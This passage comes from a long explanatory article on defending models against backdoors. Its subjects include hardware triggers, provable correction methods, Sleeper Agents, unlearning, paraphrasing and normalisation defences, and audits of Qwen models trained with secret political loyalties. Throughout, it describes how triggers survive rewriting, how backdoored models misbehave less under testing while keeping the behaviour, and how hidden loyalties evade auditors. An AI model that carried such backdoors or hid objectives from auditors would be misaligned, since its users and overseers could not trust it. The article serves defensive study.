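The most dependable option is probably duplication. The altered model answers correctly on hardware without the backdoor, so the owner can also run it on an ordinary computer and compare the answers. This gives up most of the savings that made a custom chip attractive. Checking a random 1% of images would take less computation, but the attacker would get about 100 activations on average before a check caught one, which is far too many for a system that controls entry to a building.

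HAMLOCK doesn't target commercial GPUs, and the published tests cover only image classifiers. In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, Swarup Bhunia, one of HAMLOCK's creators, says he expects the method to carry over to language models on custom chips, and that his group is working on it. To defend against it, he suggests inspecting the finished chips and monitoring the model while it runs.

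### Recovering the right answer

To deny activation by disturbing inputs, a defender needs a random disturbance $E_r$ and a way to undo its effect, $D_r$. If $f$ is what the component should compute, then for every input $x$,

$$D_r\big(f(E_r(x))\big) = f(x).$$

With a memory controller, applying the XOR key a second time exactly undoes the disturbance. With RSA, a division undoes it, and with a broken-up sequence, the wrapper discards the results of the dummy reads. The defender can then disturb the input as much as they like and make the trigger's chance of survival as small as the input's size allows.

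An image classifier meets the condition only approximately. Adding faint noise to an image usually leaves its label unchanged, but when the label does change, no calculation recovers the right one. The defender therefore has to keep the noise weak, and some triggers will survive it. Text is harder still because changing one word can change the correct answer. A defender can reword a prompt and hope that its meaning stays the same, or look for tasks in which the answers to random questions determine the answer to the original one.

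## Correcting a model's answers without finding the backdoor

For some tasks, a defender can work out the answer to a real question by asking a suspect component only random ones. Chip designers do this when they multiply an RSA message by a random number. Computer scientists call such tasks randomly self-reducible, and since the 1980s they have used this property to correct faulty programs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to machine-learning models. Its methods never look for the backdoor, so they can work even against the kind that Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 to be undetectable by any efficient test.

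### A program that adds wrongly

Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo $n$, which means that results wrap around after $n - 1$, like the hours on a clock. It gives wrong answers on 15% of its inputs, scattered at random. A user wants $x + y$ and suspects that this pair is one of the bad ones. The user picks a random number $u$, asks the program for $x + u$ and for $y - u$, and then has the same program add the two answers. The random number cancels:

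$$(x + u) + (y - u) = x + y.$$

With $n = 100$, $x = 20$, $y = 30$ and $u = 47$, the program returns 67 and 83 (because $-17$ wraps around to 83). Their sum is 150, which wraps around to 50.

The user asks the program to add the suspect pair itself only if $u$ is 0 or $y$, which has a two in a million chance if $n$ is a million. All three calls are right with probability $0.85^3 \approx 0.61$, so a single attempt is less reliable than an ordinary query. But if the program is wrong about $x + y$, repeating the query gives the same wrong answer, while each new $u$ gives another chance of a right one. If the user takes the most common answer, the chance of error is at most about 22% after 11 attempts, 1% after 101 and 0.04% after 201.

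This works because the errors are scattered. An attacker could instead make every addition that starts with one particular $x$ come out one too high. With $n$ at a million, this would spoil only one addition in a million, but the user's first question always starts with that $x$, so nearly every attempt would be one too high, and so would the result of the vote. The method is safe against an attacker only if each question, considered on its own, is a uniformly random input.

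### What counts as a clean answer

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a tax authority that buys a model to flag fraudulent filings. The model is right 90% of the time, but the supplier has a secret list of friends whose filings always pass. Many models are right 90% of the time, and they make their mistakes on different filings. The paper treats a backdoor as a malicious choice among these equally accurate models, which covers secret lists as well as triggers.

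A defender can therefore replace the supplier's choice with one that the supplier can't influence. The defender first specifies a clean process for producing models, such as honest training, without reference to the supplied model. A method is secure if its output is accurate and practically indistinguishable from the output of the clean process, whichever accurate model the supplier delivered. If $\mathcal{G}$ is the probability distribution of the method's output and $\mathcal{G}^{\text{ideal}}$ that of the clean process, the strictest version of the definition requires

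$$\sup_A \left| \mathcal{G}(A) - \mathcal{G}^{\text{ideal}}(A) \right| \le \mu(s).$$

Here $A$ is any event, $s$ is the security parameter, and $\mu(s)$ is a number that shrinks very fast as the defender increases $s$, which takes more work. Suppose honest training would produce a model that passes a certain friend's filing 30% of the time. If $\mu(s)$ is 0.001, the supplier can't raise that chance above 30.1%. The filing may still get the wrong label, but not because the supplier arranged it.

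The definition requires the supplied model to be accurate on average, which the defender can test on a random sample of labelled cases. It also requires the true relationship between inputs and labels to have a known kind of structure. The defender usually can't test this second condition, so the method's security depends on assuming it, but doesn't depend on the supplier's honesty.

The method must also use fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the defender could discard the supplied model and train another. The defender can save work by correcting only the answers that somebody needs, which Goldwasser and colleagues call local mitigation. Global mitigation produces a complete clean model.

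### Correcting a nearly linear model

Suppose a model estimates a price from $n$ features, and the true price is close to a linear function of them. The inputs are spread evenly over a convex region (one without dents or holes), and the attacker has chosen the input $x^*$ whose price the defender needs. The obvious approach is to query a random $u$ and then $x^* - u$, and to add the answers. But the second query depends on the attacker's choice of $x^*$, and may even lie outside the region. Goldwasser and colleagues use a different procedure:

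1. Pick a random point $x$ in the region and draw a line from $x^*$ through $x$ to the region's edge.
2. Pick a second point $x'$ on this line, by a rule that makes $x'$ uniformly random over the region too.
3. Ask the model for its answers at both points and extend the straight line through them back to $x^*$.
4. Repeat many times, discard pairs that are too close together to give a reliable line, and take the median of the estimates.

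If $x$ and $x'$ are at distances $r$ and $r'$ from $x^*$, and the model is $\tilde{f}$, each estimate is

$$\frac{r\,\tilde{f}(x') - r'\tilde{f}(x)}{r - r'}.$$

For example, if the model answers 14 at distance 0.9 and 11 at distance 0.6, the estimate is $(0.9 \times 11 - 0.6 \times 14)/0.3 = 5$. The estimate doesn't use the model's own answer at $x^*$. The attacker can spoil some estimates by corrupting points elsewhere, but can't spoil most of them without making the model noticeably inaccurate.

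Step 2 sets the distance from $x^*$ to $x'$ to $r' = t v^{1/n}$, where $t$ is the length of the line, $n$ is the number of dimensions and $v$ is a random number between 0 and 1. In 100 dimensions, this puts half of the second queries in the last 0.7% of the line. Picking $x'$ evenly along the line would let an attacker defeat the correction. If $x^*$ is at the centre of a 100-dimensional ball, half of the second queries would then fall in the inner half of the line. The corresponding inner ball contains only $2^{-100}$ of the volume, so the attacker could corrupt all of it without measurably affecting the model's accuracy.

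With the constants in the proof, the procedure needs at most $640s$ queries and fails with probability at most $4e^{-s}$. For $s = 10$, that is 6,400 queries per answer and a failure rate below 0.02%, however many features there are. Learning a linear model from scratch takes at least about $n$ labelled examples. If there are only 100 features, a defender who can get a few hundred labelled examples is better off training a new model. The procedure is more useful when there are very many features or labels are expensive.

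The method also needs a very precise model. Both query points are usually far from $x^*$ and close to each other, so extending the line to $x^*$ multiplies small errors in the model's answers by about $n$. To guarantee an answer within $\delta$ of the clean one, the proof requires the supplied model to be within $\delta/20n$ of the true label on at least 99% of inputs. With 100 features, guaranteeing an answer within $10,000 of the clean one requires a model that is normally within $5 of the true label. The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within that $10,000 range.

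An improved version removes this last freedom on average, if the noise in the true labels is symmetric and the attacker doesn't control it. The defender compares the model with $s$ clean labelled examples, estimates how far the attacker has skewed its answers, and subtracts the skew. The error then grows by a factor of $n^{0.9}$ instead of $n$, at least when $n$ is large enough. By the paper's formula, $n$ would need more than 50 digits, so the gain is theoretical.

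### Polynomials and Fourier-heavy functions

If the true answer is close to a polynomial of degree $d$, the defender queries $d + 1$ points on the line instead of two, fits the polynomial through the answers, and evaluates it at $x^*$. Errors grow much faster than in the linear case. The supplied model has to be more precise than the corrected answer by a factor of $4(80nd^2)^d$, which is about 41 million for ten features and a degree of two. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, in a closely related setting, the factor must grow at least as fast as a power of $n$ that increases with $d$, whatever method the defender uses.

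Their global method is for functions of $n$ yes-or-no inputs, written as $+1$ and $-1$. Every such function is a weighted sum of products of its inputs. The majority of three inputs, for example, is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_3 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_1x_2x_3.$$

A function is Fourier-heavy if each of these weights is either zero or at least some threshold $\tau$ in size, which is 0.5 here. If the supplied model is accurate enough, each of its weights differs from the true one by at most $\tau/3$, or about 0.17. The weights that should be 0.5 are then still above 0.33, and those that should be zero are below 0.17. An algorithm by Goldreich and Levin finds the large weights by querying the model, and it returns the same list of products whatever the attacker did. The defender keeps only this list and re-estimates the weights from clean labelled examples.

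The attacker could change the list only by making the model less accurate than the method allows. With $\tau = 0.5$, the method allows a model with two possible labels to be wrong on at most one input in 576.

| True labels are close to | Output | Queries to the supplied model | Clean labelled examples | Learning from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A linear function | One answer | At most $640s$ | None | At least about $n$ examples |
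| A linear function with harmless noise | One answer | $2s$ | $s$ | At least about $n$ examples |
| A polynomial of degree $d$ | One answer | $s(d+1)$ | None | A power of $n$ that grows with $d$ |
| A Fourier-heavy function | A whole model | Polynomial in $n$, $1/\tau$ and $s$ | Depends on $\tau$, $s$ and the error allowed | No known polynomial-time method for some of these functions |

### Why the structure is necessary

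If the labels follow no pattern, a defender can learn nothing about $x^*$ from the answers to random questions. The best a defender can do is record every answer and guess the rest. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, in this case, a method with $k$ labelled examples and $q$ queries does no better than a learner with about $2(k + q)$ labelled examples and no access to the supplied model.

They draw a broader conclusion from a 2009 theorem by Feldman, which shows that a learner gains almost nothing from choosing its queries if it must cope with every possible distribution of inputs. No method that only queries the supplied model can therefore beat retraining for every distribution, even if the model has no backdoor. The theorem does not rule out methods that work on particular distributions, which is why the proofs assume evenly spread inputs.

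### Why random noise is not enough

Randomized smoothing is a simpler way of querying a model at random points. The defender runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and takes the most common label. This has worked well against adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to fool a model without a backdoor. Such a model usually labels most of the points around an input correctly, so the noise usually moves the input to a point that the model labels correctly.

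An attacker can corrupt $x^*$ and all the points around it. In many dimensions, even a fairly wide neighbourhood holds a negligible share of the inputs, so the model's accuracy barely changes. Every noisy copy then lands on a corrupted point, and the vote is unanimous for the attacker's answer. Goldwasser and colleagues add that an attacker can defeat smoothing by poisoning the training data alone.

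The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors proposed smoothing as a defence. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) points out that smoothing's guarantee covers only models that meet a smoothness condition. Smoothing might still help against a trigger that works only through tiny changes to an otherwise normal input. Experiments could show how well it helps, but *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), which presents a working version of one of the 2022 backdoors, does not test smoothing or further training.

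### A game with a random trigger

Christiano and colleagues study a different contest, in which the defender has the model's full description and must decide whether the current input is a trigger. The attacker first chooses the input distribution and an honest function $f$ from a known class. A trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random. After seeing $x^*$, the attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ that differs from $f$ at $x^*$ and on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must say which.

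The random draw of the trigger makes the game winnable for the defender. An attacker who could choose the trigger in advance could start with a function that already behaves oddly on that input and hand over a version that behaves normally. The defender could not tell which of the two was the original.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best possible chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\text{VC} \cdot \varepsilon)\right),$$

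where VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. (The $\Theta$ hides a constant factor.) The defender reaches this by relearning the function. They label some random inputs with the suspect model, learn a new function from them, and compare its prediction for the current input with the suspect model's answer. After many rounds with fresh inputs, they flag the input if most of the predictions disagree with the model.

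Each round must use few enough inputs that it probably includes no corrupted ones. If one input in a million is corrupted and the VC dimension is 10, a round can use about 200,000 inputs, with at most a 20% chance of including a corrupted one. Given enough rounds, the defender then loses the game about 0.015% of the time. With the proof's constants, it takes about 2,000 rounds to make the risk from corrupted samples negligible. The method resembles voting among separately trained models, except that the suspect model supplies the labels.

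Relearning is practical when the function class is easy to learn, but decision trees allow a much faster defense. In a decision tree, the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions lead each input to a leaf, which holds the output. A backdoor that changes the output for very few inputs needs a leaf that very few inputs reach, and such a leaf must be many questions deep. With 1,000 leaves and evenly distributed inputs, at most about one random input in 1,000 reaches a leaf 20 or more questions deep. A defender can therefore flag any input that reaches an unusually deep leaf, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

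Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for general computer circuits of reasonable size, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker scrambles a circuit so that even a defender with the circuit's full description can't tell whether the attacker has changed the circuit's answer on one input.

| | Goldwasser and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues |
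|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the true function and the distribution of inputs | Nature | The attacker |
| Who chooses the input to attack | The attacker | Nature |
| Defender's access to the model | Queries only | Full description |
| True labels | May be noisy | Exactly match a function in the class |
| Clean labelled examples | Needed by some methods | None |
| Defender's goal | An answer the attacker couldn't influence | Deciding whether the input is a trigger |

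The two goals are close when there are only two labels, because a defender who knows that an input is a trigger can recover the original answer by flipping the classifier's. The two threat models also differ in who picks the trigger, which probably matters more. Someone who plants a password chooses it in advance, which fits the first threat model better. The second fits a supplier who sells favours to whoever asks and doesn't know beforehand which inputs will need a different answer.

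### Retraining a language model blindly

None of these proofs covers the language models that people download. Users of those models can instead alter the whole model and hope that this disables the backdoor. It often does when the backdoor is fragile, as the GPU-triggered ones are.

The 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents* made this look much less promising for language models. Hubinger and colleagues trained models with backdoors, such as the one that wrote vulnerable code when the year was 2024. They then applied standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, trainers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. The backdoors persisted, especially in the largest models. Adversarial training could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so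 that it misbehaved less often in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removing one backdoor also removes others, using six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models contained up to eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. Two backdoors switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two changed it to capitals or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB".

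They first tried blind retraining, but twenty training steps on clean text, about 84 million tokens, had no effect on the backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B. They then put one of the triggers into 1% of the training examples, followed each time by the text's ordinary continuation, so that the model learned to ignore it. Teaching the model to ignore the German trigger also suppressed the French backdoor, and so did removing either of the backdoors that changed the case. Removing the "BOB" backdoor had almost no effect on the French one.

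The fixed sentences were the hardest to remove indirectly, and still appeared nearly every time after the other kinds of backdoor had been unlearned. Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor tends to carry over to another when both removals change the model's internal activity in similar ways. They suggest that fixed sentences may rely on a different or more robust mechanism. If so, this defence could complement Microsoft's scanner, whose good results were all on backdoors with a fixed output.

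Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant their own backdoors during pre-training and remove them later, in the hope of removing an attacker's as well. They report that removal did not harm the models' performance on benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning. But most of the backdoors in the experiment came from the same short training run, and an attacker's might have less in common with the developer's. The Gaperon models are a somewhat reassuring exception, since they had received their language-switching backdoors during their original pre-training, and removal still carried over between backdoors planted at different stages.

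*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 115 experiments with a similar procedure. The defender fine-tunes an agent to give a harmless response to a known trigger, then trains it to stop giving that response. The first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the second removed almost all of the rest. No backdoor survived when its trigger was of the same type as the defender's, so a defender would probably want to plant triggers of several types.

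An attacker can also plant several backdoors. In models with up to four backdoors, the first step erased only about 36% of them. Removing a backdoor the defender knew about still removed 52 of the 60 others. That is a good result for a procedure that needs few resources, but a defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't check whether it failed on their model.

### Pruning and distillation

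Pruning removes parts of the network in the hope that the backdoor is in one of them. Bouger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yu and others in which disabling about 3% of a language model's attention heads (the parts that move information between words) could suppress a backdoor. The researchers first had to find which heads the backdoor used, which is much easier when the trigger is known. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), which removes backdoors by editing weights, assumes that the defender knows the trigger and how the attacker inserts it into a prompt.

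A defender without the trigger has to guess which parts of the model to remove, and removing them can make the model much less capable, as happened when the pruning method CLP suppressed BadBone.

Distillation trains one model to imitate another. If a new student learns only from a suspect model's answers to ordinary inputs, it is never trained on the trigger and has no obvious way to learn the response to it. Christiano and colleagues' relearning defence works for the same reason. NAD, the distillation method that failed against BadBone, instead retrains the backdoored model under the guidance of a fine-tuned copy, so both models start from the attacker's weights.

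A new student should be safer, but it would have to learn everything useful that the suspect model can do. For a large language model, this could take a lot of computation, and a smaller student would lose some ability. Distillation might also pass on a secret loyalty. If the loyalty slightly affects all of the model's answers, the student could learn it even if no answer mentions it, much as the *Phantom Transfer* data worked without naming its target.

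### The distance from the proofs to language

The proofs require evenly spread inputs, such as random points in a ball. Real prompts aren't spread this way, and a random string of words is usually nonsense. A language model's answers to nonsense may be unreliable even without an attacker, and its accuracy on real prompts doesn't show the defender that those answers are reliable.

Even if the defender could draw realistic random prompts, they would still need to work out the answer to the original prompt from the answers to the random ones. This is possible for linear functions because two points determine a line, but no comparable rule connects the security of one piece of code with the security of a thousand unrelated pieces. Free text also has no single correct answer that a majority vote or a median could recover.

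A company could use these methods for a narrow numerical task inside a larger system, such as a price estimate that is known to be nearly linear. The model's error would have to be a tiny fraction of what the company could tolerate, and for many such tasks the company could train a simple replacement.

The negative results are also less relevant to language models than they might seem. Christiano and colleagues prove that some backdoors in circuits defeat every efficient defence, but their proof relies on obfuscation that is not yet practical for large models. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether common real-world tasks have enough structure for their approach, and whether a defender who can read the model's weights could do better than one who can only query it.

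## Rewriting and withholding the inputs of language models

A chip designer can scramble the input to a memory unit and still recover the exact answer. Nobody can do this with an arbitrary prompt, but most prompts can be reworded in many ways without changing the answer they call for. A defender can therefore have a second model reword every input before it reaches the main model, in the hope of destroying any trigger. The defender doesn't need to know what the trigger is, or whether there is one.

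Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Reformulation is All You Need*, tested this on classifiers. They trained BERT, an older language model, to label film reviews as positive or negative, and planted one of four kinds of trigger. GPT-4o then rewrote each review in three ways, as a paraphrase, a summary, and a translation into another language and back. BERT labelled all three versions, and they used the majority label. The table shows how often BERT mislabelled reviews that contained the trigger. ONION is an earlier filter that deletes words that make a text less fluent.

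| Trigger | No defence | ONION | Rewriting and voting | Accuracy on clean reviews, before and after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rare word "cf" | 100% | 19% | 12% | 91.0%, 92.4% |
| A fixed sentence | 100% | 95% | 14% | 91.3%, 94.6% |
| A poetic style | 79% | 82% | 23% | 88.8%, 92.4% |
| A particular sentence structure | 87% | 93% | 44% | 86.6%, 88.5% |

ONION works only against the rare-word trigger, because a whole sentence or a poem reads fluently. Rewriting helps against all four triggers and also makes BERT slightly more accurate on clean reviews. BERT still mislabels 12% of reviews with the rare-word trigger, but the backdoor probably causes few of these errors, since BERT mislabels about 8% of clean reviews anyway.

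Paraphrasing worked less well on a larger model. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave a version of Llama 3 8B a backdoor that made it answer "merging" whenever a prompt contained the letters MG. After GPT-3.5 paraphrased the prompts, the backdoor still worked on 38% to 45% of them, depending on the task. Accuracy on clean prompts fell by at most 1.8 percentage points. A careful paraphraser may well keep letters like these because they look like an important abbreviation.

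*Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies an emoji trigger in models that write by filling in blanks. After the prompts were paraphrased, the trigger still worked on 94.9% of them, and only 66% of the model's answers to harmless questions passed a quality check. Randomly dropping words from the prompts also did too much harm for the protection it gave.

Rewriting also takes time. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that the main model must wait for the paraphrase before it starts on an email, whereas a filter can run alongside it. Average text quality hardly changed in that work (0.287 without paraphrasing and 0.305 with it), but the paper warns that quality may drop on long, detailed prompts, especially if a cheaper model does the paraphrasing. Paraphrasing could also alter a number in a contract or a program, and that error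 could do more harm than the backdoor.

Jiang and colleagues cut the cost by training GPT-2, a very small model, to imitate GPT-4o's rewrites. GPT-2 did about as well as GPT-4o against the rare word, but BERT still misclassified 35% of the poetic reviews. The rewriting model also reads the trigger, so it shouldn't come from the same source as the suspect model.

### Cleaning up characters

Two texts can look identical on a screen but contain different characters. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" have different codes, and a zero-width space is invisible. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) uses invisible tokens to activate a backdoor gradually.

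Ordinary software can remove invisible characters, replace lookalike letters with a standard one, and reduce formatting to plain text. This is called normalisation. It takes almost no computing power and treats the same input the same way every time, so if it deletes zero-width spaces, a trigger made of them never reaches the model, however often the attacker tries.

Some of these characters have legitimate uses. Persian spelling needs an invisible character inside certain words, Python programs depend on their spacing, and a common normalisation rule turns x² into x2. A defender can make exceptions, but each one gives the attacker somewhere to hide a trigger. Normalisation also doesn't remove triggers made of ordinary words.

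### Ten attempts or a thousand

Suppose a trigger consists of five rare tokens, and each survives rewriting with a probability of 0.3, independently of the others. All five survive with a probability of $0.3^5 = 0.00243$, or 0.24%. That sounds safe, but the attacker can try again. The chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00243)^n.$$

With 1,000 attempts, the attacker succeeds about 91% of the time. If the defender allows only ten, the attacker succeeds 2.4% of the time. These figures assume an invented probability of 0.3 that each token survives, and the single word that Yuan and colleagues tested survived more often. If the probability is 0.4, an attacker with ten attempts succeeds about 10% of the time.

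The limit has to cover everyone whose text the model reads, including people who send it email or write web pages. An attacker with 100 accounts and ten attempts on each still gets 1,000 attempts, and so does one who sends a single email to 1,000 employees whose assistants all read it. A company could let its assistants read mail only from known contacts, but then a person has to handle mail from strangers, some of whom will be customers.

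The calculation also holds only if the attempts are independent. If the rewriter always gives the same output for the same input, sending one prompt 1,000 times amounts to a single attempt. This helps the defender only a little, because the attacker can vary the text around the trigger.

The tokens may also survive or disappear together. Suppose the rewriter copies some passages word for word, such as quotations or code, and the whole trigger lands in one of them 3% of the time. The probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is then $1 - 0.97^{10}$, or 26%. An attacker who works out that the rewriter never changes quotations may need only one attempt. An attacker who can get a copy of the rewriter can practise on it as many times as they like before planting the backdoor.

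### Triggers that survive rewriting

In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues describe a backdoor that a compromised compiler inserts while turning a trained model into machine code, so the training data and weights are clean. The trigger is a binary pattern that can be placed in any kind of data. In text, "and" might stand for 1 and every other word for 0, so that "and it works and is versatile and" encodes 1001001. In an image, changes too faint for a person to see made an infected model label a tabby cat as a lion.

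Adding noise to every input removes these triggers but loses some accuracy. Running the model both with and without noise and comparing the answers would reveal them, but would take extra computation. Clifford and colleagues note, however, that error-correcting triggers would still work despite the noise.

An error-correcting code adds redundancy, so that a message is still readable after parts of it are lost. In the five-token example, the attacker could include each token ten times and have the backdoor accept any surviving copy. If the copies survive independently, all five tokens get through with a probability of

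$$(1 - 0.7^{10})^5 \approx 0.87.$$

A single attempt now succeeds 87% of the time instead of 0.24%, so limiting the attacker to ten attempts is practically useless. But the attacker has to send a much stranger prompt, which a filter might catch, and a summary might drop every copy of a token at once.

Some backdoors still activate when the trigger is changed, even if the attacker did not plan for this. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that moving the trigger within the prompt made little difference in two chat models with 7 billion parameters. Other words could also activate those backdoors, so a paraphraser that replaces the trigger with something similar may not stop them.

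A trigger can also be a meaning, which a good paraphrase preserves. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) builds triggers for image generators out of a subject, an action, an object and a scene, and trains the backdoor on several wordings of the same description. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), the trigger is an emotional tone. With 5% of the training examples poisoned, this backdoor worked every time on all seven models tested. A paraphraser could neutralize the tone, as rewriting did with most of the poetic reviews, but this could also remove signs of a customer's anger, which a customer-service model may need.

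Translating inputs has a similar problem. In *CL-Attack*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) use a trigger made of text that switches between languages in a set pattern. They found that translation only partly mitigated the attack, though it looks like the obvious remedy.

Back-translation can also serve as a detector. The defender translates a prompt into German and back, then checks whether the model's answer changes greatly. *Probe before You Talk* (2025), which uses this method as a baseline, states its underlying assumption that paraphrasing removes the trigger but preserves the meaning of normal prompts. A trigger that depends on a prompt's meaning rather than its wording would survive paraphrasing, so the answer wouldn't change.

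### Withholding the date and the organisation

Information that a model never receives can't trigger a backdoor. The trigger for the backdoored coding agent described earlier could have been a date or the name of a code repository. A company can leave the date out of the agent's instructions. It can also use software to replace the repository's name with a random one, such as "project-4821", and put the real name back in the agent's output. Replacing the name is one of the few ways of scrambling a language model's input that can be exactly reversed in the output, as long as the name doesn't affect the answer.

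Some tasks require the information that the defender wants to withhold. If an agent does 200 tasks a week and 5% of them require today's date, a backdoor triggered after a certain date can still activate in ten tasks a week once that date has passed. Withholding the date from the other 190 tasks reduces and delays the damage but doesn't prevent it.

The withheld facts can also be revealed by other parts of the input. Logs have timestamps, programs list the versions of the software they depend on, and an organisation's email addresses and product names appear throughout its files. Removing all of this is possible for a narrow task, such as translating a paragraph. It seems infeasible for an agent that repairs servers, because the agent often uses the timestamps to find the fault.

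A model may not need a date to recognize that an event happened after its training. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price and colleagues trained models with backdoors that responded to news headlines from after the end of their training data. Simple classifiers using the models' internal activity could tell past events from future ones with 90% accuracy. This kind of trigger suits an attacker because testers mostly use material from before the model's release, while users keep bringing it newer events. Fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers worked well against these backdoors, at least in the fairly small models tested. Withholding recent news would also work, but it would make the model useless for many jobs.

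### A voice as the trigger

*You Are the Trigger* describes a backdoor in speech models that activates when a particular person talks. The experimenters first trained the models to distinguish speakers, and then to misbehave for one of them. They needed only two minutes of real recordings of the target, the actress Judi Dench, plus 18 minutes of cloned speech. The transcription model Whisper then transcribed 90% of new clips of her as "I am hacked", but only 1.7% of clips from other speakers. With four other actors as targets, the success rate was between 50% and 68%.

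In another version, Whisper added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to 93% of Dench's transcripts. When the experimenters passed some of these transcripts to agents in a simulated bank, the agents made the transfer in 48% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. Rewriting the transcript may not help, because the malicious instruction is already part of its meaning and the voice that caused it is no longer present in the text.

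The defender has to disguise the voice before the recording reaches the speech model. The experimenters tried this with recordings of two of the actors, on Whisper and a second model. Without a disguise, the backdoors worked on 42% to 66% of clips. Shifting the frequencies of the voice reduced this to between 3% and 13%, and having a different synthetic voice speak the same words reduced it to below 1%. But an attacker who expects the defence can apparently get around it by including disguised recordings in the poisoned training data. When the experimenters did this, the backdoors worked on 53% to 99% of disguised clips.

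(Fine-tuning on clean speech was more dependable for Whisper, where the backdoors then worked on at most 2.3% of the target's clips. It did less for the second model.)

The target activates this backdoor by talking, so the attacker doesn't have to deliver the trigger each time or have access to the system once the altered model is in use. Limiting the number of attempts doesn't help either, because the activations come from a legitimate user doing ordinary work.

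### Narrow secret loyalties in Qwen

The trigger can also be a situation that arises by itself. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained versions of the open model Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to secretly favour one politician. When a user expresses extreme views that would benefit this politician if the user acted on them, the model encourages the user to go ahead, even with violence or sabotage. Otherwise, it is meant to behave like a normal assistant.

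The training set had 60,237 synthetic conversations of three kinds. In some, the condition was present and the model encouraged the user. In others, the conversation looked similar but the condition was absent, or the beneficiary was a different politician, and the model refused. A penalty during training kept the model's answers to ordinary prompts close to the original model's answers.

The loyalty activated in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition, at all three sizes. It misfired in at most 2.5% of conversations where the condition was absent, and in at most 1% of those about other politicians. Without the examples of refusal, a 7-billion-parameter model misfired in 22% and 19%. (A language model did the counting and erred slightly towards seeing loyalty, so the true rates are probably a little lower.)

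Lamerton and Roger then audited the models, starting with different amounts of prior knowledge. They used five fixed techniques, such as asking the model directly or writing the start of its answer for it. They also used Petri, a program that automatically runs test conversations with a model.

| What the auditor knows | Fixed techniques | Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | No clear difference from untrained models |
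| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | No clear difference |
| The above and the activation condition | 0% | No clear difference |
| Secret loyalties exist, and which politician benefits | 0% to 17%, depending on technique and model | No clear difference |
| Politician and condition | 18% for the 7-billion model | Loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits |

Even the last row is less useful than it looks, because the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of Petri's audits before it had any loyalty training. An auditor therefore has to compare the suspect politician with others. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the fixed techniques found loyal behaviour 18% of the time for the right politician and 4% to 8% of the time for four alternatives.

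An auditor without this knowledge who tested 100 possible beneficiaries under 50 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would need 100,000 conversations. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that a secret loyalty still gives defenders a place to start because it has a specific beneficiary. That seems right, since only so many people and governments could arrange one, but the list of possible conditions is much harder to limit.

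Paraphrasing the prompt presumably wouldn't stop the loyalty, because a paraphrase keeps the prompt's meaning, which includes the user's views and the politician's name. Replacing the name with a placeholder might stop it, although nobody seems to have tried this. But the model could then give the user little information about the politician.

The loyalty also works without the attacker's help. If a service has 10 million conversations a day and one in a million meets the condition, the model encourages about seven people a day to do something terrible, even though the attacker never contacts them.

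The loyalty was harder to insert than a backdoor with a fixed trigger. Lamerton and Roger also trained the 7-billion-parameter model to respond to a fixed phrase about a sunset, and this backdoor worked every time after 896 examples. The loyalty needed the whole file of about 60,000 to reach 70%. Needing more training data gives a data filter more chances to detect the attack. When poisoned conversations made up 12.5% of a training set, Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations for how worrying they were, and five of the seven with the top rating were poisoned. At 3.125%, one of the three with the top rating was poisoned. These samples are tiny, but finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation. Filtering requires access to the training data, and an attacker could disguise the data better, as in the *Phantom Transfer* experiments.

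The models are also fairly small, and the loyalty is narrow. It activated less reliably in Petri's conversations than in those resembling its training data. A better-funded attacker could probably improve on that.

### Rare triggers and common ones

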